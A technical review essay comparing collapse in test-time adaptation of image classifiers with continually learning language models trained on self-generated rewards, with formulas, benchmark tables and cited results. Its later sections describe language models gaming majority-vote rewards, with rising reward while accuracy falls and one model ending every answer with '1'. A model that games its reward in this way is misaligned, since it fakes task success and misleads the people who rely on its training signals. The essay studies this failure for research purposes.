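# Do collapse results from test-time adaptation carry over to continually learning language models?

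## What is being compared: classifiers that adapt and language models that keep learning

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model during use, on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Researchers developed it mostly for image classifiers, which lose accuracy when incoming images differ from their training images. A continually learning language model is one whose weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) keep changing after release because of what it encounters in use. Classifiers that adapt during use often become more accurate at first, but later become less accurate than they were before adapting. Whether to expect the same of language models depends on how similar the two set-ups are, and they are less similar than the shared vocabulary makes them seem.

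### The classifier

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes by outputting a probability for each class. ImageNet, the standard large benchmark, has 1,000 classes. The classifier trains on labelled pictures, but after release it gets no labels and the pictures change. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a self-driving car that trained on clear daylight and then meets fog and snow. The classes and their meanings stay the same, since a car in fog is still a car, but their appearance changes.

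Pictures arrive in batches, and after each batch the method takes one step:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α ∇L(x(t); θ(t))

Here θ is the weights, x(t) is the batch, α is the step size and L is the loss, which the step should lower. In the continual setting that Maharana and colleagues survey, the model processes each batch once, has no access to its original training data, and by default never returns to its starting weights. There are no labels, so L has to be computed from the model's own predictions.

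The usual choice is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. The entropy of this prediction is 0.673 (using natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 0.693 for an even split. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a lower entropy, 0.325, so entropy minimisation pushes the prediction from 0.6/0.4 towards 0.9/0.1. The entropy formula doesn't include the true class, so if the picture shows a dog, the same step makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer.

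*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the standard method of that name, found that on a benchmark of corrupted photographs, predictions with lower entropy also had lower error rates. Confidence therefore carried some information about correctness, so it could stand in for labels. *Tent* also notes that minimising entropy on a single picture can put all the probability on whichever class is ahead. The method guards against this by optimising a whole batch at once, over weights that all the pictures share. However, a classifier can still reach zero entropy by answering "cat" with full confidence to every picture. Output like this, which hardly depends on the input, is called degenerate output.

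A method closely related to entropy minimisation trains on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own top predictions treated as correct answers. At 0.6/0.4 the pseudo-label is "cat", and supervised training then lowers −log 0.6, which again raises the probability of "cat". The two methods differ in how strongly they affect predictions on undecided pictures. At 0.6/0.4, the gradient with respect to the gap between the two classes' raw scores is about four times as large for the pseudo-label as for entropy. Many methods keep only pseudo-labels above some confidence threshold. Under a severe shift, wrong labels can pass the threshold too, and each update on a wrong label can make later labels worse. Maharana and colleagues call this error accumulation.

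Tent and many of its successors change only a small part of the network. A normalisation layer takes each channel (one internal feature of the image), subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. Tent re-estimates the mean and standard deviation from the incoming batch and trains γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters, to minimise entropy. All other parameters stay fixed. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the weights are the only remaining record of the training data, so altering them freely could pull the model away from what it had learned. A later method paper, *MixTTA* (2026), describes the restriction as a guard against overfitting and collapse.

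The guard is not sufficient, since Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, found that Tent ended up less accurate than the same classifier without any updates. They count a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the non-adapting original. From here on, collapse also requires that the model does not recover. A collapsed model's output may be less accurate without being degenerate.

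### The language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the text it has to respond to, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats. A complete answer sampled this way is called a rollout. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and two rollouts for the same prompt usually differ. A classifier produces one probability distribution per picture, while a language model produces one per token, perhaps several hundred for a worked maths problem, and has no preset list of possible answers.

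Supervised training raises the probability of given text. Reinforcement learning instead gives each rollout a numerical reward and makes the higher-scoring rollouts more likely. A common method compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If four rollouts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, their average is 0.75, so the first three get a weight of +0.25 and the fourth gets −0.75. The update then makes the first three more likely and the fourth less likely. Some versions also divide the weights by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) trained its main model on 256 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, so each weight update used 4,096 rollouts.

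Trainers often want to limit how far the model moves. The usual measure is the KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is 0.226 for the move from 0.6/0.4 to 0.9/0.1. A typical training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of the updated model from a reference model, so a larger β penalizes movement away from the reference more heavily. The penalty is optional, and Wilson and colleagues trained without it.

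The other common restraint is the LoRA adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to reduce the memory and compute needed for fine-tuning. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W₀, which has about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a product BA, where B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. With r = 8, there are 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% of the original. B starts at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. Because W₀ stays frozen, deleting the adapter restores the original model.

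LoRA, like training only scale and shift, updates few parameters, but it restricts the model in a different way. Scale and shift can only stretch or offset features that the layer already computes, whereas LoRA's update BA can combine them into new ones, and as the rank r grows, LoRA approaches training the whole model. A small adapter may therefore not protect a language model in the same way, or to the same degree, as a small set of scales and shifts protects a classifier.

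Most released language models do not learn in this sense. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic explainer, notes that telling a model in a chat that it did well does not change its weights. Providers update their models centrally, every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). A model can still use feedback while it remains in the context, the text the model is given as input. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement disappears once that text is removed.

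Some people think learning from context is good enough. They argue that if six months of work experience fitted into the context, nobody would need to write it into the weights. The podcaster Patel describes this argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, though his title indicates that he expects otherwise. A model that learns only from its context has no updated version that could perform worse than the original, so the question of collapse does not arise.

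*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) gives an example of a language model system that keeps learning, built from two small Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The base model stays frozen. Each day the system attempts 30 tasks, such as finding and buying a product in a simulated web shop. A judge picks the attempts worth learning from, a LoRA adapter trains on them overnight, and the next day starts with the new adapter. Some runs simulated a year of this cycle.

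### Four signals to learn from

What such a system learns from matters more for the comparison than how it updates. There are four main candidates.

When a language model keeps learning from **text written by others**, it trains to predict documents or facts that came from outside, so every token has a right answer that the model did not supply. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), for example, trains a model on twenty facts, each one sentence long, one after another. Each update starts from the weights left by the last, and the paper tests whether the earlier facts remain usable. The main worry is forgetting. An older field, also called continual learning, has long studied forgetting with labelled tasks, several passes over the data and replay of old examples. Maharana and colleagues stress that test-time adaptation usually has none of these. A new corpus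 may also include text that the model itself generated, in which case part of the training signal is the model's own output.

**Its own outputs, scored by itself.** He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call such scores intrinsic rewards and trace one family of them back to test-time adaptation for images. A typical member of that family rewards a rollout y for low average entropy over its tokens:

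r(x, y) = −(1/|y|) Σ H(next-token distribution at position t)

This turns Tent's objective into a reward, with tokens in place of classes. Another family of methods rewards agreement among rollouts. Suppose eight rollouts for a maths problem end in the answers 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 9. Under a majority-vote reward, the five that end in 12 get 1 and the rest get 0, whatever the true answer is. The majority answer is a pseudo-label chosen by a vote among samples. A model can also judge its own attempt, and Kongsilp tested this kind of judge among others.

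**A language model can learn from its own outputs when an outside check scores them.** Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. He and colleagues give the example of an antiderivative, which a program can test numerically at a few points. Similarly, code can be run against tests, and a proof can be passed to a proof checker. The result doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but the method needs a sound check, which many tasks lack. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several ways of keeping a model up to date and found that online reinforcement learning adapted best to changed facts but remained sensitive to noisy rewards.

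**Users' reactions.** People correct, complain, thank or leave. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn this into a signal by computing the probability of each token in the model's answer twice, with and without the user's next message in the context:

log π(token | conversation, user's next message) − log π(token | conversation)

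In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, and objects when the model replies with a full sentence. Training then makes tokens less likely if the model rates them lower after reading the objection. The signal comes partly from outside the model and partly from the model itself, because the user supplies the objection but the model interprets it.

Human feedback can also be unreliable. Kongsilp points out that people are often polite about failures, and that a user may be unable to see whether the task succeeded. A single message may also imply several changes that suit different situations. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* warns that a message may give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

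Training on self-scored output is the closest match to the classifier's situation, because it is the only case where no outside signal can contradict a confident mistake. The match is still loose, since a language-model trainer can sample many answers to one prompt and return to that prompt in later passes. The purpose usually differs too, because the adapting classifier is recovering a skill it had on clean images, while people usually train language models on self-generated rewards to improve at problems the models often fail.

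### What it would mean for a finding to carry over

"Does collapse transfer?" bundles together at least four questions, and they can have different answers.

The mechanism carries over if language models also decline because updates raise their confidence whether or not it is deserved. Even then, the symptoms may differ. A language model could end up giving one answer to every question, much as a classifier can end up assigning every picture to one class, but its answers could also shrink to almost nothing or repeat themselves, which a class label cannot do.

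Time until failure is hard to compare across the two settings because a "step" means different things in each. The long benchmark runs of Press and colleagues contain 7.5 million images in batches of 64, or roughly 117,000 updates. Kongsilp's system takes at most 40 steps a night, so at most 14,600 in a year. A thousand steps is less than 1% of the classifier run but would take the nightly learner at least 25 nights. We can infer little about one setting from a step count in the other unless we also know how much each step changes the model.

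To prevent collapse, Press and colleagues reset their classifier to its original weights every 1,000 steps. The classifier loses little, because it only needs to readjust to the current conditions. A language model is just as easy to reset, especially with a LoRA adapter, but resetting it erases whatever it has learned since the last reset, which defeats the purpose of continual learning. A remedy could therefore prevent collapse in both systems but be worth using in only one.

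There are three competing views of how much should carry over. The same-mechanism view, which draws on He and colleagues, is that training on intrinsic rewards strengthens whatever the model already favours, as entropy minimisation does in a classifier, and so leads to collapse where confidence is a poor guide to correctness. The errors-that-cancel view, from Wilson and colleagues, is that wrong self-made labels do little damage as long as they push the shared weights in unrelated directions on different prompts. The source-of-signal view, which builds on Kongsilp's experiments, is that the outcome depends on who or what selects the attempts used for training, and on how many failed attempts are included.

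## What the classifier experiments found

Early tests of adapting classifiers used one kind of image damage at a time, and researchers restored the original weights before the next. A system in use is not reset this way. Around 2022, researchers began running the methods without resets and found that Tent's performance declined. Several newer methods included safeguards against this decline. In 2023, Press and colleagues tested whether the safeguards worked, using streams of images ten times as long as the earlier ones. Most of what follows comes from their study.

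### One step of Tent

Tent processes images in batches of 64 in these experiments. The classifier normalises each batch with that batch's means and standard deviations and outputs 64 predictions, which count as its answers. Tent then adjusts every scale γ and shift β slightly to lower the average entropy of these predictions. The next batch starts from the new γ and β but uses its own means and standard deviations, so lasting damage can build up only in γ and β.

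How strongly a prediction pulls on the weights depends on its confidence. With two classes, and a probability p for the class that is ahead, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the gap between the two raw scores is

−p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p))

For a classifier that chooses between two classes and gives one of them probability p, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the gap between the two logits is 0 at p = 0.5, −0.097 at 0.6, −0.198 at 0.9 and −0.045 at 0.99. Where the derivative is negative, lowering the entropy widens the gap. Tent minimizes entropy, so its gradient on the gap is largest for images the classifier is already fairly sure about and shrinks as the classifier approaches certainty.

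Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that the gradient vanishes when all classes are equally likely and when one class has all the probability. A trained classifier rarely starts out assigning equal probability to all classes, so they expect Tent to push predictions toward full confidence, whether in the right classes or in the same class for every image.

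### A benchmark long enough to show the decline

The usual test images come from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five severities. Earlier continual tests joined the 15 corruptions at top severity into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues argued that this stream is too short to reveal a slow decline, and that it switches abruptly between corruptions, whereas fog or dust on a lens builds up gradually. They also objected that some corruptions are much harder than others, so accuracy varies for reasons unrelated to the updates.

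Press and colleagues' replacement, Continually Changing Corruptions, applies two corruptions to each image. One fades while the other grows, in steps of a quarter of a severity level. To hold the difficulty constant, they first measured the accuracy of an un-adapted ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on each combination of two corruptions and two severities, using more than 463 million corrupted images. Each run then moves through combinations that keep the un-adapted accuracy near a target of 34% in the easy version, 17% in the medium version and 2% in the hard one. If an adapting classifier's accuracy falls during a run, harder images are therefore unlikely to be the cause. Each version has nine runs of 7.5 million images each, covering three speeds of change and three orderings of the corruptions.

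### Which methods survived

ETA adds two filters to Tent. It skips images whose predictions have an entropy above about 2.76 (0.4 times the maximum for 1,000 classes) and images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones. Among the remaining images, it gives more weight to those with more confident predictions. EATA is ETA plus a penalty for moving the model's parameters away from their original values.

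CoTTA keeps two copies of the classifier, a student that trains and a teacher that supplies the student's targets. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. At every step, CoTTA resets 0.1% of the weights to their original values. Press and colleagues proposed RDumb as a deliberately simple baseline. It is ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps.

Their accuracies for ResNet-50, in per cent, were:

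| Method | Earlier 750,000-image stream | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent scores below the un-adapted classifier everywhere, and three other methods not in the table scored below it in all three versions of the new benchmark. CoTTA and ETA are more instructive because both look sound on the earlier stream. ETA has the second-best score there and still does well on the new benchmark's easy version, but it drops to 1.1% on the medium version.

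The method in the batch statistics row involves no training. It re-estimates the means and standard deviations for each batch and leaves γ and β unchanged. It gains less than EATA or RDumb, but it never collapses, because nothing accumulates from one batch to the next. The collapse therefore comes from the entropy updates. Re-estimating the statistics is harmless here, and on the medium version it raises accuracy by more than ten points.

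Run length has a large effect on Tent's accuracy. Maharana and colleagues list Tent at 62.5% error, or 37.5% accuracy, for a ResNet-50 run on 75,000 images, 5,000 for each of the 15 corruptions. Press and colleagues measured 15.6% accuracy on the stream of 750,000 images and 1.4% on the medium version, which is about as difficult but has 7.5 million images. The un-adapted classifier scores between 17% and 18% on all three, so a researcher who stopped after 75,000 images would conclude that Tent roughly doubles accuracy. The comparison is rough because Maharana and colleagues compiled their figures from other publications and training settings may differ.

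EATA is the only previously published training method that stays above the un-adapted ResNet-50 throughout, and it also improves on the other un-adapted convolutional networks in the study. It did worse than no adaptation on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, scoring 38.5% on the medium version against 42.0% without adaptation. Strengthening the penalty that holds the weights near their original values lowered accuracy further, to 27.8% when the penalty's coefficient was raised from 2,000 to 3,000 and to 16.5% when it was raised to 4,000.

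Press and colleagues changed how EATA decides which weights to protect. The official code uses clean ImageNet images for this. They considered that a breach of the rule against access to training data, so they used the first 2,000 images of the stream instead. Their result may understate what EATA can do with clean images.

RDumb did better on that transformer, scoring 50.2%. On the medium version, it beat the un-adapted classifier with all nine networks, by margins from 20 points or more on the smaller ResNets to about 3 points on a Swin transformer. But on the hard version, the same Swin transformer scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation. Resetting limits how long errors can accumulate, but it does not guarantee that adapting between resets improves accuracy.

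Resetting the model at fixed intervals is crude, but it works well because each reset causes a short period of poor predictions and prevents a longer decline. On held-out corruptions, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. The exact interval matters little unless resets are very frequent. On a test stream built from the held-out corruptions, accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000, but only 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps.

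### How the same loss can help and then harm

To see how entropy minimisation can do both, Press and colleagues built an example with only two input numbers per data point. The two classes form clouds centred at −1 and +1 along one axis, the signal direction. The model is a normalisation layer followed by logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs into a score s and converts it into a probability:

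s = w₁γ₁x₁ + w₂γ₂x₂, probability = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

The example tilts all the data by 45 degrees, so that each input number mixes signal and noise. The model first learns from clean, labelled points. The clouds of points then rotate by 20 degrees, and extra noise spreads them out, mostly across the signal direction. Tent adapts the model to the changed data by adjusting only γ₁ and γ₂.

Tent can lower entropy by adjusting the two scales in two ways. It can enlarge both by the same factor, which makes every prediction more confident without changing any point's predicted class. For example, a point with a score of 0.405 has a probability of 0.6, and multiplying both scales by 5.4 raises that probability to 0.9. Tent can also change the ratio of γ₁ to γ₂, which rotates the boundary between the classes. Confidence rises if the score comes to depend on a direction in which the points are widely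 spread, because more of them then lie far from the boundary. Accuracy rises if that spread comes from the difference between the classes and falls if it comes from noise.

Press and colleagues ran the example with two amounts of noise. When the larger component of the added noise had a variance of 4, the boundary turned to a direction of high accuracy and stayed there. With a variance of 25, it also turned towards high accuracy at first, but continued past it to a direction where entropy and accuracy were both low. The loss function stayed the same throughout, but turning the boundary to lower entropy first raised accuracy and then reduced it.

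Tent used the same batch of all 300,000 points at each of 60,000 steps, so neither an unlucky batch nor a change in conditions can explain the decline, and neither is necessary for collapse. The model ends up confidently wrong, but unlike models in real failures, it never gives every point the same answer. This is because the points are centred on zero and the model has no shift to learn, so the boundary always runs through the middle of the data and each class keeps about half the points.

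The example also predicts that the adapted weights will keep growing, because larger weights always make predictions more confident. Press and colleagues found this growth in every layer of a ResNet-50 that ran ETA without resets on the medium version, and it continued long after accuracy had collapsed. But the growth was not yet apparent around the time of the collapse, so monitoring the size of the weights would not have given warning in time. They conclude that penalising large weights is not enough to prevent collapse.

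### One class for every image

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method called SAR, gives the clearest account of what a collapsing classifier outputs. It first examines the normalisation layers. If a batch is small, mixes several corruptions or contains mostly one class, its mean and standard deviation are a poor guide to the images as a whole. Some networks avoid this by using group or layer normalisation, which normalises each image separately. Niu and colleagues found that Tent was more stable on these networks, though it still sometimes collapsed.

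They then recorded the predictions of such a network, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, while Tent adapted it to images with Gaussian noise. Adaptation worked well at severity 3, but at severity 5 the network moved towards assigning every image to the same class, although the true classes varied. The gradient's size jumped as the collapse began and then dropped almost to zero, which fits the formula above, since a fully confident prediction no longer changes the weights.

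Niu and colleagues infer that certain noisy images produce large, misleading gradients that throw the model off course. SAR responds in two ways. It skips images with high entropy, which removes some of the large gradients. For the rest, it minimises the highest entropy that any small change to the weights could produce:

minimise over θ: max E(x; θ + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here E is the entropy and ρ sets the largest change to the weights that is considered. This favours weights around which the entropy is fairly flat, so one bad update does less harm. As a last resort, SAR restores the original weights when the running average of the entropy gets very low, because collapsed models are extremely confident.

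*REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern when a classifier updated itself after every image. A few early images had a high loss, and the classifier soon predicted the same class for everything. Averaging over a batch would have diluted those images, so this case supports the idea that individual bad examples can set off a collapse. The timing of the gradient jump in SAR's experiment is weaker evidence, since a model that is already drifting could also produce large gradients. The two-dimensional example collapses even with all its data in one batch. Noisy images probably speed up the failure, but filtering them out does not remove its cause. ETA, which also filters by entropy, still fell to 1.1%.

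In their study of ranked entropy minimisation, Han and colleagues plot the class probabilities of a vision transformer as it adapts with Tent. At the third corruption in the sequence, the model's accuracy drops sharply and its probabilities for different images converge on a single point, so its output no longer depends on the image.

Their main results, however, show Tent with a mean error of 51.0%, better than the 55.8% of the un-adapted network. Han and colleagues explain that entropy minimisation remains stable when the learning rate is low, although the network then adapts less. How far and how fast a classifier declines therefore depends partly on the learning rate, and with a low one Tent can get through a sequence of 15 corruptions. That sequence is far too short to tell whether a low rate prevents the decline or only postpones it.

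Training on pseudo-labels failed more dramatically in the same comparison. It beat the un-adapted network on each of the first nine corruptions, with an error of 45.7% against 54.2% on the ninth. On the tenth, fog, its error jumped to 93.8%, with no warning in the earlier error rates. The next corruption, a change in brightness, was the mildest of the 15. The un-adapted network had an error of only 26.4% on it, while the pseudo-label network had an error of 98.5% and stayed above 98% to the end. Because it did not recover even on easier images, this is collapse in the full sense.

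Han and colleagues' remedy covers parts of each image that the network relies on most. Training then pulls the predictions for heavily covered images towards those for lightly covered or complete ones, and requires predictions to have lower entropy when more of the object is visible. A classifier that gives the same fully confident answer to every version cannot meet that requirement. The method reached a mean error of 39.2%, compared with 35.7% for a network trained on the true labels.

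### What later work has confirmed and changed

Work from 2026 still treats collapse as the central problem of long runs. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, describe the end state as a few classes for all inputs, and they measure how close a classifier is to it. They average the raw scores over a batch, turn the average into probabilities p̂, and compute

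C = Σ p̂(c) log p̂(c), summed over the classes c

This is the negative of an entropy, so a high C means the batch as a whole leans towards few classes. C differs from the confidence of individual predictions, which Tent increases. Suppose a classifier gives one picture 0.99 for cat and another 0.99 for dog. Both predictions are confident, but they average to an even split, so C is low, at −0.693. If both pictures get 0.99 for cat, C rises to −0.056. On the hard version of the benchmark, Lim and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when C was higher, with a correlation of −0.88. The variety of the outputs might therefore give a usable warning, unlike the size of the weights.

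They reset the classifier when C rises above its running average. The further it rises, the more layers return to their original weights, starting from the output end, where earlier research suggests that damage from wrong labels begins. They object that RDumb resets on a fixed schedule regardless of the actual risk and discards everything the classifier has learned, so accuracy drops after each reset and takes time to recover. They report a 44.12% improvement over the best previous method on the hard version, presumably a relative gain. Applied to RDumb's 9.6% on ResNet-50, that would be about four percentage points.

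The benchmark may also have suited RDumb's schedule. In the medium version at the middle speed, moving from one corruption to the next takes an average of 34 steps of 2,000 images, or about 1,060 updates, which is close to the reset interval of 1,000. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) instead resets the model when the entropy of its predictions departs sharply from its recent average. On the medium version, its accuracy averaged 44.2%, against 41.6% for fixed resets. Nearly all of the advantage came at the faster speeds, and at the slowest speed accuracy was 45.2% against 44.7%. This is a small single-author project with runs of only a million images, and the paper reports inconsistent figures for the size of the gain. Its result agrees with that of Lim and colleagues, though, and both methods still rely on returning to the original weights.

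Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, disagree. Press and colleagues ran Tent on a corrupted version of it for 100 million images without a collapse. Maharana and colleagues state that Tent's error on CIFAR-10's corruptions can exceed 50% after ten rounds, which would be worse than the un-adapted classifier's 43.5% error. Seto and colleagues also saw their single-image collapse on CIFAR-10. Settings such as batch size may explain the disagreement. At least, entropy minimisation does not fail on every task within the run lengths tried so far.

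Maharana and colleagues also report that Tent did worse than no adaptation at labelling every pixel of street scenes. After ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow, Tent scored 54.2 and the unadapted model scored 56.7. They attribute this to the network's layer normalisation, which Tent was not designed for. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Niu and colleagues' finding that layer normalisation makes Tent more stable, and the cause remains unclear.

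The findings whose transfer to language models is in question are these:

1. Adaptation first raises accuracy, then lowers it below the level of the un-adapted classifier.
2. Nearly all methods that keep accumulating updates fail in the end on at least some networks, including methods with built-in safeguards.
3. Short tests hide the failure and can rank a method that will collapse among the best.
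4. Confidence rises as accuracy falls.
5. The outputs shrink to a few classes, often to a single one.
6. Harder shifts hasten failure.
7. Periodic resets to the original weights match or beat more elaborate safeguards, although resets that respond to warning signs may do better still.

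## The case that language models collapse for the same reason

Tent makes a classifier's predictions more confident, and several methods from 2025 do the same to a language model's answers. He et al. cite Tent as an earlier use of this idea.

Besides low token entropy, confidence rewards include the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens and the probability of the whole rollout. Another, self-certainty, measures how far the next-token distributions are from uniform.

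He and colleagues argue that all of these rewards, and majority votes, lead to sharpening, which moves probability towards outputs the model already prefers. Whether sharpening helps depends on the pretrained prior, which is what the model knows and prefers before the updates begin, and in particular on how far its confidence tracks correctness. They expect that rewards from an outside check, such as a proof checker, would not depend on the prior in this way.

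### How a vote strengthens the leading answer

He and colleagues work the argument out for majority voting. Take a single prompt and a model π₀. Training looks for a new model π that maximises

average reward − β D(π‖π₀)

At the best π, shifting a little probability from one rollout to another gains nothing. The quantity r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must therefore be the same for every rollout y, which gives

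π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rollouts with the most common answer have a reward of 1, so the optimum multiplies their probability by e^(1/β) before rescaling. All other rollouts have a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its odds change to

p*/(1 − p*) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.718. If that answer starts with a probability of 0.40, its odds rise from 0.667 to 1.81, which raises its probability to 0.64. If each later round starts from the updated model and the same answer wins again, the probability rises to 0.83 and then 0.93. This happens whether or not the answer is correct. The "majority" answer only has to be the most common one, even if it gets less than half the votes.

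Actual training takes one gradient step per vote, which moves the probability only part of the way from p to p*.

The calculation also measures the KL divergence in each round from the latest model, so the starting point moves. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, it would hold the probability at 0.64 when β = 1. But trainers choose far smaller values. With β = 0.005, the formula multiplies the odds by e^200 (about 7 × 10^86), so the optimum still puts practically all the probability on the majority answer. This fits the result He and colleagues got when they added a penalty of that strength, which delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Their own explanation is that the reward and the penalty conflict, which makes training erratic. Their default runs have no penalty.

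Their theorem concerns what happens when the voting continues indefinitely. It makes two assumptions:

1. The majority answer to the prompt never changes.
2. Every update raises that answer's probability, by at least some fixed fraction of the distance to p*.

The probability of the majority answer then converges to 1, and its distance from 1 shrinks geometrically. If every update reached its optimum, each would eventually multiply that distance by e^(−1/β), or 0.37 for β = 1. The final model always gives the answer that won the first vote, though it may still reach it by different routes, in the same proportions as before. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) stated a similar proposition earlier, that majority-vote training drives the most likely answer's probability to 1 whether or not it is correct.

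To check the assumptions, He and colleagues took four competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark and trained on each one alone, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On one problem, the leading answer's share grew from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The leading answer stayed the same on all four problems.

For most of the confidence rewards, He and colleagues sketch an argument but don't prove it. The sketch assumes that more probable rollouts earn higher rewards, which may not hold when rollouts differ in length. For example, a 10-token rollout with an average log-probability of −1 has a total of −10, while a 100-token rollout with an average of −0.12 has a total of −12. The longer rollout is less probable, but a reward based on the average ranks it higher. The theoretical argument is therefore weaker for the rewards that most resemble Tent.

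### Runs that rise and then fall

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. Each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts each. They based rewards on majority votes in one run and on the true answers in another. They tested the models on problems from three school competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and averaged accuracy over 32 rollouts per problem.

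At first, training with majority voting worked as well as training with the true answers, or better. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising, so training still looked successful by that measure, but accuracy on the competitions fell. Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those based on the true answers, fell too.

He and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature, the number of problems per update, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts for five different intrinsic rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates, so that most updates used rollouts from an outdated model, caused collapse within 20 steps. With 32 rollouts per problem, the model collapsed within 180 steps, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A larger sample identifies the model's most common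 answer more reliably, so chance errors in the vote are unlikely to be the cause.

They finally combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, but that run collapsed too, after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes. They suggest that the decline may be a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem, and elsewhere call it inevitable. Their evidence doesn't quite support calling it inevitable. Self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved much when they varied the number of rollouts, and training sets of 128 problems or fewer stayed stable under majority voting. The decline also came at different times in different model families, and some rewards led to very short answers while others led to repetition.

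In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had already found this pattern in a larger model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, on majority votes among 32 rollouts. When the training problems came from MATH or past AIME competitions, the votes worked about as well as true answers, although accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training went beyond two passes. On the harder DAPO problems, accuracy roughly doubled, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a run with true answers kept improving. Qwen3-14B-Base, which is twice as large and not specialised in maths, also collapsed on DAPO.

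The reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped when accuracy began to fall. By step 1,200, the 7B model was producing incoherent text and ending every answer with the number 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal solution, because rollouts that agree on every prompt get the full reward, whatever they agree on. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture also reaches zero entropy. Output that ignores the input can fully satisfy both training objectives, and this is a closer parallel between the language model and the classifiers than anything in the theorem.

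Difficulty also mattered, as it did for classifiers. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the 7B model trained for three passes, about as many steps as one pass through the full set, without collapsing. This worked even when they judged easiness by how strongly the rollouts agreed, which requires no true answers. The reward on the easy problems soon settled at about 0.9, which left little to learn from and perhaps little pressure to find a shortcut. They also found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their tests, and that they could decide when to stop training using true answers for only 1% of DAPO.

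Neither of these experiments with votes tests Tent's own objective. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer in *No Free Lunch*. They trained Qwen models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems, using three confidence rewards, including low token entropy, instead of majority voting. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level, though a maths-specialised model kept improving throughout. Some runs ended with extremely large gradients and suddenly shorter answers. Niu and colleagues also saw the gradient jump when their classifier collapsed.

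The early gains deserve a closer look, because they may have a different cause from Tent's. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues counted answers that were correct and in the required format separately from those that were correct but badly formatted:

| Step | Correct and well formatted | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
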